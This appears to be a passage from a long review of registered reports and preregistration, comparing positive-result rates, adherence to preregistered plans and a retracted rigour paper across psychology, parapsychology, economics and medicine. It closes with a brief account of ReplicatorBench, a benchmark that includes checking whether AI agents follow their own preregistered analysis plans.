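Many early registered reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding, and this may partly explain the lower rate of positive results. In an earlier version of the data, presented in the talk *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019), 42 of 68 registered reports contained a replication, while none of the 142 standard articles did. The positive-result rate was 36% for registered reports with replications (15 of 42) and 54% for those with only original work (14 of 26), a difference that could easily be due to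 chance (p = 0.11). According to the preprint of *An Excess of Positive Results*, leaving out direct replications in the final data raised the rate for registered reports from 44% to 50%, still 46 points below the rate for standard articles.

An earlier count in Allen and Mehler's *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* (2019) gave a similar figure. It covered every clearly stated hypothesis in 113 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine. The data supported 39.5% of the hypotheses (95% confidence interval 33.9–45.3%), with 45.5% supported in novel research and 34.0% in replications. Allen and Mehler had no comparison sample of their own, so they relied on published estimates that 5–20% of findings in the ordinary literature are null. They showed that registered reports would still differ greatly from standard articles if the true figure were 30%. Their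 confidence intervals treat hypotheses as independent, but hypotheses in the same article often succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Both teams started from the Center for Open Science's list of published registered reports, two months apart, so they must have read many of the same articles. Their two counts therefore confirm each other less than they seem to. Their agreement does suggest that, for those articles, counting all hypotheses instead of only the first makes little difference.

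### Matching articles from the same journals

Only three journals in the data Scheel and colleagues used had published both registered reports and standard articles. The rest of the comparison was between different journals, and a journal that offers registered reports may also be stricter about its other papers. A fairer test would take both kinds of article from the same journals.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, compared 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with 340 standard articles. O'Mahony matched each report with two articles from the same journal and around the same time that were as close as possible in topic, design and sample. The matching was decent but far from perfect. O'Mahony rated 36% of the standard articles as very relevant to their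 registered report, 56% as somewhat relevant and 7% as somewhat irrelevant.

A coder could identify no hypothesis in 30 of the registered reports and 99 of the standard articles. Excluding these left 140 registered reports and 241 standard articles. O'Mahony then calculated the share of each article's hypotheses that the results supported. On average, results fully supported 35% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 62% of those in a standard article. If partial support also counts, the averages are 46% and 78%.

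O'Mahony's averages for standard articles and registered reports differ by 32 percentage points, well below the range of 40 to 64 that fits the data of Scheel and colleagues. The gap is still large, and the matching makes it more convincing. O'Mahony describes the two studies' results as very similar, citing medians of 50% for registered reports and 100% for standard articles when partial support counts. But a median of 100% means that at least half of the standard articles supported all their hypotheses, which is a much weaker result than Scheel and colleagues' finding that 96% supported their first.

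The thesis's coders knew which articles were registered reports, and O'Mahony did not preregister the analysis because the coding rules were still changing. The thesis also cites the Center for Open Science's list as of October 2019, so it probably includes many of the registered reports in the two earlier counts.

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, extended the comparison to sport and exercise science. They wrote their study as a registered report, so they had to fix their method in advance, which is reassuring because small coding decisions matter so much in this literature. But after screening 4,693 records, they found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis, which they matched by journal and year to 59 standard articles.

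The result for the first hypothesis was positive in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the standard articles (p = 0.095). With only ten registered reports, a single article moves their rate by ten points, so this result is compatible with both no gap and a very large one. Across all hypotheses, 41 in the registered reports and 162 in the standard articles, the rates were 54% and 79%, a clearly significant difference. However, the 41 hypotheses came from only ten articles.

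### A field where the right answer may be "almost never"

Nobody knows what the positive-result rate in psychology should be. Some of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, and an unbiased literature would report many of those as positive, so a rate of 44% could be too high, too low or about right.

The expected rate of positive results is easier to estimate in parapsychology. Its experiments mostly test extra-sensory perception, the supposed ability to learn things without the ordinary senses, and psychokinesis, the supposed ability to influence objects or living things with the mind. Most scientists doubt that either exists. If they are right, sound tests at the usual threshold should produce significant results about 5% of the time by chance, and a much higher rate would suggest selective reporting, flawed experiments or some other problem.

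Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot compared the early registered reports in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* with the ordinary papers published alongside them. A research assistant removed the front pages, which showed whether a paper was a registered report, and shuffled the papers before two of the authors coded them. This is the only comparison here with blinded coders.

In the 25 registered reports, 11 of 131 hypotheses were significant, or 8.4% (95% confidence interval 4.0–16.8%). In the 35 ordinary papers, 66 of 232 were significant, or 28.4% (21.5–36.4%). At a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce about 7 significant results in the registered reports, close to the 11 observed, and about 12 in the ordinary papers, far fewer than the 66 observed. Differences in subject or period did not seem to explain the gap, since adding either to the statistical model made no significant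 difference.

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, repeated the exercise with modern studies. Since 2012, the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh has run a registry that reviews the plans of confirmatory studies, asks for changes to almost all of them, and then makes them permanently public. These studies are not registered reports, because no journal promises to publish the results, but the registry's review is much closer to Stage 1 review than anything an ordinary registry does.

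By November 2025, 38 confirmatory studies on the registry had posted results. They tested 100 hypotheses, of which 16 were significant (16%, 95% CI 9.4–24.7%). In unregistered experiments from the same nine journals, 95 of 204 hypotheses were significant (46.6%, 95% CI 39.6–53.8%). Because one experiment can test several hypotheses, Wiseman and Watt also counted the experiments with at least one significant hypothesis. They found 14 among the 42 registered experiments (33%) and 59 among the 93 unregistered ones (63%).

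The 16% is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than the earlier 8.4%, because its interval lies entirely above 5%. But registration cannot fix flaws in the experiment itself, such as the two Wiseman and Watt mention: poor randomization and "sensory leakage", in which participants pick up the answer through their ordinary senses. The analysis also lacks results for 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies, and failed studies may be more common among those 15. Watt helped set up the registry, and she and Wiseman coded both groups of studies, so an independent check would be useful.

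### How the same paper can be positive or negative

Suppose a psychologist publishes a paper that tests three hypotheses about napping. The first is that people who nap will recall more words than people who stay awake, both an hour later and a week later. The results support this after an hour but not after a week. They don't support the second hypothesis, that nappers will recognize more faces, but they do support the third, that nappers will feel more alert.

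Whether this paper has a positive result depends on the rule:

- If only the first hypothesis counts and partial support is enough, as in the comparison by Scheel and colleagues, the paper is positive.
- If the first hypothesis needs full support, the paper is negative.
- If the coder takes the share of all hypotheses, the paper scores 33% for full support, or 67% with partial support included.
- If the coder splits the first hypothesis into two, one for the hour and one for the week, the first becomes fully supported and the paper is positive after all. Its overall score is now 50%.
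- If one supported hypothesis is enough, as in Wiseman and Watt's count of experiments, the paper is positive.

Such choices also change the figures in real data. In O'Mahony's sample, counting partial support raises the positive-result rate by 11 points for registered reports and 16 for standard articles, which widens the gap from 27 points to 32. The level of the hypothesis affects the gap even more. The average share of broad, article-level hypotheses with full support was 18% in registered reports and 64% in standard articles, compared with 38% and 62% for the most specific hypotheses.

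Looking only at the first hypothesis could exaggerate the gap. Scheel and colleagues suggested that researchers may put their successes first in standard articles but keep to the planned order in registered reports. The sport science data give this idea little support. Counting all hypotheses instead of only the first lowered the positive-result rate for standard articles by 7 points, as expected if successes come first, but the rate for registered reports fell by 16 points, so the gap grew. With ten registered reports, this is weak evidence.

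The search phrase may also distort the comparison. Scheel and colleagues' search would have missed a standard article that said "we expected" instead of "we tested the hypothesis", but a registered report with the same wording would still have been included. Articles that use the phrase may report positive results more often than others, for instance because an author who settled on a hypothesis after seeing the results can state it very clearly. O'Mahony didn't use the phrase to select standard articles and found a lower positive-result rate for them than Scheel and colleagues did, but also changed the journals, the fields and the way of counting, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the phrase.

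Coders also have to work out what the hypothesis is. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) note that many registered reports don't give enough information to identify the specific hypotheses, despite Stage 1 review. O’Mahony found that on average only 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, about the same as in standard articles (68%). Coders have to interpret the rest, and those who know which format they are reading may do so in the direction they expect.

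Estimates of the positive-result rate for standard articles vary even within a single field. In sport and exercise science, Tsai and colleagues put it at 79% or 86%, but *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of sports science journals in which few articles were preregistered, gives 55.5% for 1,206 articles with a hypothesis. When researchers compare registered reports with a rate from another study, as Allen and Mehler had to, the gap they find therefore depends heavily on the benchmark they choose.

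### The comparisons side by side

In every comparison, the registered studies had a lower positive-result rate, by 16 to 52 percentage points, whichever rule the coders used. Wiseman and Watt cite two more comparisons in psychology, in which some or all of the preregistered studies were registered reports. The rates were 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, and both gaps are close to the low end of that range.

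Gaps in percentage points can mislead when baseline rates differ widely. The gap in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was only 20 points, but hypotheses in ordinary papers were 3.4 times as likely to yield significant results as those in registered reports. The ratio was 2.2 in Scheel and colleagues' data, and in sport science it was 1.2 for first hypotheses and 1.5 for all hypotheses.

For psychology and health research, O'Mahony's 27 to 32 points is a safer estimate of the gap than the usually quoted 52 points. The 52-point figure comes from comparing articles in mostly different journals, and a search phrase was applied to only one of the two groups.

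| Comparison | Registered studies | Comparison group | What counted as positive | Registered | Comparison | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | 71 articles | 152 articles | First hypothesis, full or partial support | 44% | 96% | 52 |
| The same, without direct replications | Original studies only | Standard articles | First hypothesis, full or partial support | 50% | 96% | 46 |
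| Allen and Mehler, psychology and biomedicine | 113 articles | Published estimates | Share of all hypotheses | 39.5% | 80–95% | No matched sample |
| O’Mahony, psychology and health | 140 articles | 241 articles, same journals | Average share of hypotheses, full support | 35% | 62% | 27 |
| The same | 140 articles | 241 articles, same journals | Average share of hypotheses, full or partial support | 46% | 78% | 32 |
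| Tsai and colleagues, sport and exercise science | 10 articles | 59 articles, same journals | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| The same | 41 hypotheses | 162 hypotheses | Share of all hypotheses | 54% | 79% | 25 |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, parapsychology | 131 hypotheses | 232 hypotheses, same journal | Significant result | 8.4% | 28.4% | 20 |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology (reviewed registry) | 100 hypotheses | 204 hypotheses, same journals | Significant result | 16% | 46.6% | 31 |
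| The same | 42 experiments | 93 experiments | At least one significant hypothesis | 33% | 63% | 30 |

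## What the difference in positive results can and cannot show

Registered reports have a lower rate of positive results than standard articles, but this difference alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Publication bias and p-hacking may have inflated the rate in standard articles, or registered reports may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know what the rate would be without publication bias or p-hacking.

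### How many positive results to expect

Suppose researchers test each hypothesis once, as planned, and publish every result. Let *p* be the share of their hypotheses that are true (not a p-value). A study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result with a probability equal to its power. A study of a false one does so with probability alpha, the significance threshold. The expected share of positive results is

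*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × alpha

If half of the hypotheses are true, power is 80% and alpha is 5%, the expected share of positive results is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. That is close to the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found in registered reports, but it doesn't show that half of psychologists' hypotheses are true. With the same alpha, the expected share is about 44% if 41% of the hypotheses are true and power is 100%, or if all of them are true and power is 44%.

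The 96% positive rate in standard articles is much harder to reach. If every hypothesis were true, the positive rate would equal the average power, so the average study would need 96% power. If some hypotheses were false, it would need even more. Even with perfect power, about 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true. Neither seems plausible, given the low power of most psychology experiments.

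Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive. If a hypothesis is true and a study tests it on two independent outcomes with 80% power each, at least one result will be positive 96% of the time. Even then, the overall rate would be 96% only if every hypothesis were true. Some kind of selection must therefore have contributed to the rate in standard articles, and this argument doesn't depend on registered reports.

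### How much selection it would take

Suppose the studies behind standard articles would also produce 44% positive results if their data were analysed as planned. Of 100 finished studies, 44 would be positive and 56 negative. If all 44 positive studies were published and made up 96% of the literature, the literature would contain 44 ÷ 0.96 = 45.8 studies. About 1.8 of these would be negative, so only about 3% of the 56 negative studies would be published.

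Measured publication filters can be much weaker than this. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials get published, compared with 48% of negative ones. The same filter would turn a true positive rate of 44% into a published rate of 62%, which would account for 18 points of the 52-point difference. The filter in psychology may be stronger, but publishing only 3% of negative results would be extreme.

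The answer also depends on which comparison one trusts. O'Mahony's matched articles had average rates of 46% and 78% with partial support included, and a filter that lets through about 24% of negative results would produce that gap. (This is only a rough figure, because journals publish articles, not single hypotheses.)

P-hacking could account for part of the difference by turning some of the 56 negative studies into positive ones before anyone submits them. If it does, every row of this table results in a literature that is 96% positive.

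| Negative studies that p-hacking turns positive | Positive studies | Negative studies left | Share of these that reach print |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 56 | 3% |
| 25% | 58 | 42 | 6% |
| 50% | 72 | 28 | 11% |
| 75% | 86 | 14 | 26% |
| 93% | 96 | 4 | 100% |

The simulation by Simmons and colleagues suggests which rows are realistic. Its four kinds of flexibility together turned about 59% of negative results positive. At that rate, journals would have to publish about 14% of the remaining negative studies to match the two totals, 44% and 96%. But nobody knows how many researchers use all four, and every row fits those totals equally well.

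Which row is right matters to anyone designing a review process. If it is the first, a promise to publish would fix the problem even without a plan. If it is the last, a binding plan would be enough. Registered reports include both, so their lower rate of positive results can't show which one was needed.

HARKing would affect the totals in the same way as p-hacking. O'Mahony looked for signs of it in 12 registered reports and 12 standard articles, and found them only in the standard articles. The format's supporters would predict this, but 24 articles are too few to establish how much of the gap in positive results HARKing explains.

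### Other explanations for the gap

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes the comparison by Scheel and colleagues as "a controlled test". The study had a comparison group, but authors chose which format to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *An Excess of Positive Results* is more careful, and calls reduced publication bias or fewer false positives "a plausible factor" in the difference.

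Most of the gap remains among original studies, so replications can't explain most of it. Leaving out direct replications closes only 6 of the 52 percentage points, and the earlier version of the data, limited to original work, suggests about 10. Even these figures may overstate the role of replications as a rival explanation. Replications often fail because the original result was a false positive, and in those cases the low rate of positive results is itself a consequence of p-hacking and publication bias in standard articles.

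Authors may save their riskier hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a researcher who chooses between a safe project and a risky one and whose career depends on the results that stay on the record. Risk becomes more attractive when journals also publish failures, because a failed risky project otherwise earns the researcher nothing. In the model, this makes researchers with a strong reputation especially likely to become less cautious. They take on more risky projects, including less promising ones, and a smaller share of these succeed. The paper contains no data, but it shows how positive results could become rarer even if nobody had ever p-hacked.

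If both formats have 80% power, standard articles can't honestly report more than 80% positive results, even if all their hypotheses are true. Riskier hypotheses in registered reports could then explain at most 36 of the 52 percentage points between the formats in Scheel and colleagues' data. They could explain all of O'Mahony's narrower gap, in which results fully supported 62% of hypotheses in standard articles and 35% in registered reports. At 80% power, we would expect those rates if 76% of the hypotheses in standard articles and 40% of those in registered reports were true. Matching by topic and design makes such a large difference less likely, but two studies of the same topic can still test hypotheses that differ greatly in plausibility. A direct test would be to have experts rate the plausibility of each hypothesis without knowing the format or the result.

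Whether riskier hypotheses count as a confounder depends on the question. If registered reports encourage researchers to test bolder ideas, that is a real and arguably good effect of the format, but it isn't evidence that standard articles are biased.

**Statistical power.** Registered reports would also have fewer positive results if their studies were worse at detecting true effects. The available data suggest the opposite. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared 93 preregistered studies, 16 of which were explicitly registered reports, with 900 unregistered ones. The median sample was 268 people in the preregistered studies and 89 in the others. If the true correlation is 0.16, the typical value in the preregistered studies, a sample of 268 gives about 75% power and a sample of 89 about 32%. Taking power into account therefore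 makes the high rate of positive results in standard articles harder to explain. However, if registered reports test much smaller effects than standard articles do, their larger samples might not give them more power.

People who choose registered reports may be more careful in everything they publish. If so, their standard articles should also have fewer positive results than other people's. O'Mahony found few differences in seniority, location or the number of authors, but none of these measures how careful authors are. Comparing the same authors' positive-result rates in both formats would be more informative. Without that comparison, it isn't possible to put a limit on how much of the gap comes from differences between authors.

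### Preregistration without the promise

Preregistered studies offer a useful intermediate case, since they usually have a plan but no promise of publication.

Schäfer and Schwarz looked at the first result that addressed each article's main question. It was significant in 64% of the preregistered studies and 79% of the unregistered ones. The difference was larger when researchers compared separate groups of people (63% against 84%) than when they tested the same people under several conditions (65% against 74%). However, 55% of the preregistered studies were replications. The unregistered articles went back to 1912, and 23% of them studied clinical populations, compared with 1% of the preregistered ones. Differences like these could easily explain the 15-point gap.

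The gap did not appear in a comparison of more closely matched studies. Researchers paired 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies from the same year that cited many of the same works. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The 99% confidence interval for the preregistered studies runs from roughly 55% to 79%, so a modest benefit is possible, but a gap as large as O'Mahony's is unlikely.

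The coding may have hidden some of the benefit of preregistration. For preregistered studies, the coders checked one result for each hypothesis in the plan. For unregistered studies, they counted almost every result except checks and those labelled exploratory, including some that the authors may not have meant as tests of a hypothesis. Counting these minor results probably lowered the rate of positive results for unregistered studies.

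Economists have studied the same issue without classifying results as positive. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. One of their methods, the caliper test, compares the number of results just above and just below a significance threshold. Honest analyses should not produce many more p-values of 0.049 than of 0.051, so a surplus on the significant side suggests p-hacking or publication bias.

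In economics, unlike psychology, preregistration doesn't have to include an analysis plan. The main registry requires only an outline of the trial, and about half of its users add a plan. Of the 83 preregistered articles in the sample, 44 had a plan. Preregistration by itself was not associated with less p-hacking or publication bias, but preregistration with a plan was associated with less of both, at least around the 5% threshold. Trials whose registration explicitly discussed power or sample size also showed less p-hacking.

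Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered it before it ended, so some authors may have seen data before registering. That could help explain why registration alone made no visible difference. The result for pre-analysis plans rests on only 44 articles, and most of their authors wrote the plan voluntarily. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals required plans, since authors who don't want a plan could write a vague one.

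### The plan, its detail, or the promise

These comparisons suggest that a dated registration achieves little unless the plan is detailed enough to limit the choice of analyses. The economics data support this most directly because they separate registered trials with a plan from those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an unpublished study of medical journals by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in p-values near the significance cut-offs after journals began requiring registration.

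The rate of positive results was 69% in preregistered psychology studies and 44% in registered reports. The promise to publish could explain this difference, since a 44% rate would become 69% if every positive study but only about 35% of negative ones were published. But the two rates come from different samples with different counting rules, and registered reports also add expert review of the plan, so the promise may not account for all of it.

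Studies in the Edinburgh parapsychology registry had far fewer significant results than unregistered experiments, although no journal had promised to publish them. This makes it harder to argue that the promise to publish explains most of the difference in positive results. Strict review of the plan may be enough to prevent most p-hacking. Or the registry may partly substitute for a journal, since authors can post their results there even if no journal will publish them.

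Preregistration without a promise of publication could make publication bias worse. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), on computer processing of language, raises the possibility that researchers who must commit early, but still need a positive result, will test only what they are sure will work. This would also explain a high rate of positive results without any p-hacking. If 80% of preregistered hypotheses were true and statistical power was 80%, the expected rate of positive results would be 65%, close to the rate researchers have found.

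Evidence is missing on the effect of promising to publish a study regardless of its results when the study has no preregistered plan. Results-blind review of unpreregistered studies could supply that evidence, and *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) identifies such review as an option. The *BMC Psychology* trial might have supplied it, but the trial's summary omits the necessary comparison.

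### Whether registered reports are better studies

A lower rate of positive results could also mean that the studies are poor. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to review 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison articles. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics and appeared in the same journals at around the same time (Center for Open Science, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, 2021).

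Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article in random order, focusing on the last study in each. They rated each study on eight criteria before seeing the results, seven more after reading the results and discussion, and four after reading the title and abstract. The first eight ratings are especially useful because the outcome could not have influenced them.

Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for methodological rigour, analytical rigour and overall quality, but slight for the novelty of the question, where the data were also compatible with a small disadvantage. The rigour ratings make it harder to dismiss the null results in registered reports as the product of careless work. The novelty ratings are weak evidence against the idea that registered reports test much bolder hypotheses, although a novel hypothesis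 isn't necessarily an unlikely one.

The study's main weakness is that the team could only partly hide the format from reviewers. A detailed sampling plan or a separate section for unplanned analyses can reveal that a paper is a registered report, and a reviewer who admires the format may then score it generously. The study also can't show that Stage 1 review improved anyone's work, because the journals may instead have rejected the weaker proposals. The Center for Open Science, whose staff helped lead the study, promotes registered reports, though in its announcement it calls the evidence preliminary and says a randomized trial would be the ideal test.

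### What a randomized trial would settle

Nosek et al. (2022) proposed a trial of this kind to the US National Science Foundation in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. If projects become registered reports at random, careful authors and risky hypotheses should be equally common in both groups. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance would then be an effect of the format.

The timing of the assignment determines what the trial measures. If researchers settle on a hypothesis first, the share of true hypotheses will be about the same in both groups, and the trial will measure the effect on p-hacking and publication bias. If they learn their format before they choose a hypothesis, the trial will also capture any shift towards riskier ideas.

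A trial could also show which row of the earlier table is right, provided it followed every project, including unpublished ones. Suppose 44 of 100 registered reports had positive results, while 72 of 100 teams in the standard group reported a positive result to the organizers. Suppose also that only three of the other 28 standard teams published. The difference between 44 and 72 would point to p-hacking or HARKing, and the 25 unpublished studies would point to publication bias. To separate the effect of the binding plan from that of the promise to publish, the organizers would need two more groups, one with only the plan and one with only the promise.

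Authors in such a trial would still know which group they were in, and those in the standard group might behave unusually well because someone was watching. Volunteers may also be more interested in reform than most researchers.

The number of projects needed depends on how much the format lowers the rate of positive results. If each project tests one hypothesis, detecting a drop from 62% to 35% with 90% power would take about 67 projects per group. If most of that gap comes from differences between authors and hypotheses, and the format itself lowers the rate by only ten percentage points, detecting its effect would take about 510 projects per group.

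## Checking whether the registered plan was followed

In a registered report, the Stage 2 reviewers have to check whether the authors kept to the plan. For an ordinary preregistration, this check is often left to readers who choose to open the plan.

### Comparing an article with its plan

If the psychologist with the treadmills had preregistered a shorter plan on her own, without a journal, a reader could compare her article with that plan on six items.

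| Item | Plan | Article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Walkers recall more words than sitters | The same | Match |
| Variables | Words recalled, out of 40 | Words recalled, out of the 20 that appeared only once | Hidden deviation |
| Sample size | 266 people after exclusions | 241 people, "because the laboratory closed early for repairs, which we had not planned for" | Disclosed deviation |
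| Exclusions | Anyone who writes the words down | Anyone who wrote the words down or "did not engage with the task" | Hidden deviation |
| Statistical model | A comparison of the two groups, "adjusting for relevant characteristics" | A comparison adjusted for age | Plan too vague to tell |
| Inference rule | Two-sided test, threshold 0.05 | One-sided test, p = 0.04 | Hidden deviation |

The last row alone changes the conclusion. A one-sided p-value of 0.04 in the predicted direction corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.08, so the result was not significant under her own rule.

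Anyone comparing an article with its registered plan should check the plan for analyses that are missing from the article, and the article for tests that are labeled confirmatory but were never registered.

Undisclosed deviations do the most harm. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that readers who don't consult the plan may assume it was followed exactly. When researchers disclose a deviation, readers can at least judge it for themselves.

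A vague plan is harder to check against because many different analyses fit it. If the "relevant characteristics" could be age, sex and fitness, the psychologist can adjust for any of eight combinations, including none, and still follow her plan. The choice can be far larger in studies that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of research on a brain response to mistakes, found 163 combinations of the core data-cleaning steps in 202 studies. Only 13 of the 22 preregistered studies in the wider review had registered any plan for analysing their EEG data.

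An audit that only counts contradictions between plan and article therefore favors vague plans. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (2024) avoids this by also scoring each plan's "producibility", or how well someone could conduct the study from the plan alone. Plans written with more comprehensive templates usually scored higher.

### How often authors follow their plans

Claesen and colleagues checked all 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Two had no deviations from their plans. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis. In a smaller sample, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four articles (28%)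 had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues searched for all preregistered EEG studies, including registered reports. They found 385, of which 92 had led to a published paper, according to The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*. They scored each paper on eight items: the research question, the direction of the hypothesis, which variables were collected, how those variables were defined, the sample size, data collection, exclusions and statistical methods. Fifteen papers (16%) fully followed their plans, and on average papers matched 60% of their registered plans.

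Full adherence on eight items is a demanding standard. If papers followed each item 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 17% would pass. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low pass rate, because average adherence was 60%. If the 15 fully adherent papers each scored 100%, the other 77 must have averaged about 52%.

Some of these mismatches may be omissions from the write-up rather than changes to the study. In an earlier analysis of 150 papers, Clayson found that authors reported only 63% of the information guidelines recommend. He suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they think won't affect the results. That seems plausible, but a reader can't tell whether an omission is harmless or helps the researchers' case. The EEG figures also combine preregistrations with registered reports, so they don't show how much Stage 2 review improves adherence.

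*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, which van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues presented at the Peer Review Congress, is the largest of these audits. It covers 300 pairs of psychology preregistrations and articles, published between 2017 and 2020. The audit found inconsistencies between the preregistrations and the articles in how researchers measured or manipulated variables, collected data, specified statistical models and set criteria for drawing conclusions. Later studies followed their plans no better than earlier ones. This sample included the 193 preregistered studies that had as many positive results as their unregistered matches, and poor adherence may be one reason they did not have fewer.

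In medical research, "outcome switching" means changing what a clinical trial measures as its result after the trial has begun. A systematic review by Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) found changes to the primary outcome in nearly one in three trials. A notorious case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people. As Melanie Newman described in the *BMJ* in 2010, the protocol specified eight outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. The investigators added 19 more after the initial analysis, and the drug looked effective on only four of them. The trial still helped to sell paroxetine for children and teenagers for years.

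Finding a switched outcome doesn't guarantee a correction. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues wrote to five leading medical journals about 58 misreported trials, the editors and authors were mostly dismissive.

### A paper on rigour that nobody checked

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and 16 co-authors, including Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, two of the best-known advocates of preregistration. According to a *Science* news story, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the team used preregistration, large samples and open methods to study 16 findings and reported a replicability of 86%, compared with 30–70% in some other analyses. The Center for Open Science, which Nosek directs, announced the paper under the heading *the reforms are working*.

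The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, looked for a plan covering those analyses and couldn't find one. They emailed the authors, but a week later, according to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the authors could not say whether a matching preregistration existed. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critics argue that the project was originally meant to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon scientifically could weaken the effect, not to measure replicability.

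The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice cites, among other problems, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024), one of the reviewers in the investigation, adds in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the paper claimed preregistrations for its pilot studies, but she could find only a handful. Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes the authors' reply that they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". One of the critics, commenting on Jessica's post, denies that this was just an embarrassing mistake.

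The retraction shows that a false claim of preregistration can get through peer review and into print, though not that preregistration fails or that the 16 findings won't replicate. The manuscript had been reviewed at another journal before *Nature Human Behaviour*, and two referees had complained about missing details on the pilots, but the published paper still claimed a plan that didn't exist. Checking that claim only required opening the registrations and looking for the analyses. The authors' reputations may have made this seem unnecessary.

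Clayson suggests that journals recruit reviewers who will commit to reading the preregistration carefully. Journals could also require authors to quote, next to each confirmatory result, the passage of the plan that specified the analysis. Authors would then be the first to notice when a result has no matching passage.

### When a change to the plan is justified

Strictly following the registered plan isn't always good science. The autism review lists several reasons why authors may need to deviate, including unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan, missing details and assumptions that turn out to be false. For example, an author who keeps to the planned statistical model after learning that the data violate its assumptions may get the wrong answer.

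Many disclosed changes are mundane. In one experiment in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, the researchers excluded a participant after realizing that they had taken part in the previous experiment. The researchers had no registered rule for this, so they reported the exclusion and added one to their next plan. *The inherence bias in preschoolers’ explanations for achievement differences* discloses that its plan listed follow-up questions that the researchers never asked, because the plan contained an error.

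To judge a deviation, a reader needs to know what the researchers knew when they made it and how much the conclusion depends on it. Researchers can easily test how much a change to the analysis affects the conclusion by running both the registered and the changed versions.

| | Both versions give the same conclusion | The versions give different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| The authors had not seen the outcome data | Accept the change | Accept the change if the reason is sound, and report both results |
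| The authors had seen the outcome data | Accept the change, and report both results | Keep the planned analysis as the confirmatory one and label the new one exploratory |

The psychologist's switch to a one-sided test belongs in the bottom right cell if she made it after seeing a two-sided p-value of 0.08. Readers have to rely more on timing to judge changes to data collection, such as her smaller sample, because she can't run the study again with the missing 25 people. If the laboratory closed before she had looked at any recall scores, stopping early reduced the study's power somewhat but gave her no chance to pick a favourable moment. If she had been checking the results every week, she might have used the repairs as an excuse to stop when the results looked favourable.

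Sometimes the planned analysis is plainly wrong and can't serve as the confirmatory result. An analyst who hasn't seen the results can choose a replacement. If everyone has seen them, the honest option is to call the new analysis exploratory and test it on fresh data.

### Whether AI agents keep to their plans

An AI agent that carries out its own plan can also deviate from it. ReplicatorBench, a test for such agents, uses 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human researchers have already tried to replicate. The agent writes a preregistration, runs the analysis on new data and decides whether the claim held up. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the benchmark evaluates, among other things, whether the agent followed the preregistered plan.

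*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) reports no separate score for whether the agent followed its plan. In the final stage, the agent checks what it ran against what it had planned, compares its results with the original study and draws a conclusion. A language model grades 13 items from this stage, and the paper reports only their average. The grader compares the agent's answers with the human replicators' report, so even a high score doesn't prove that the agent followed its own plan.

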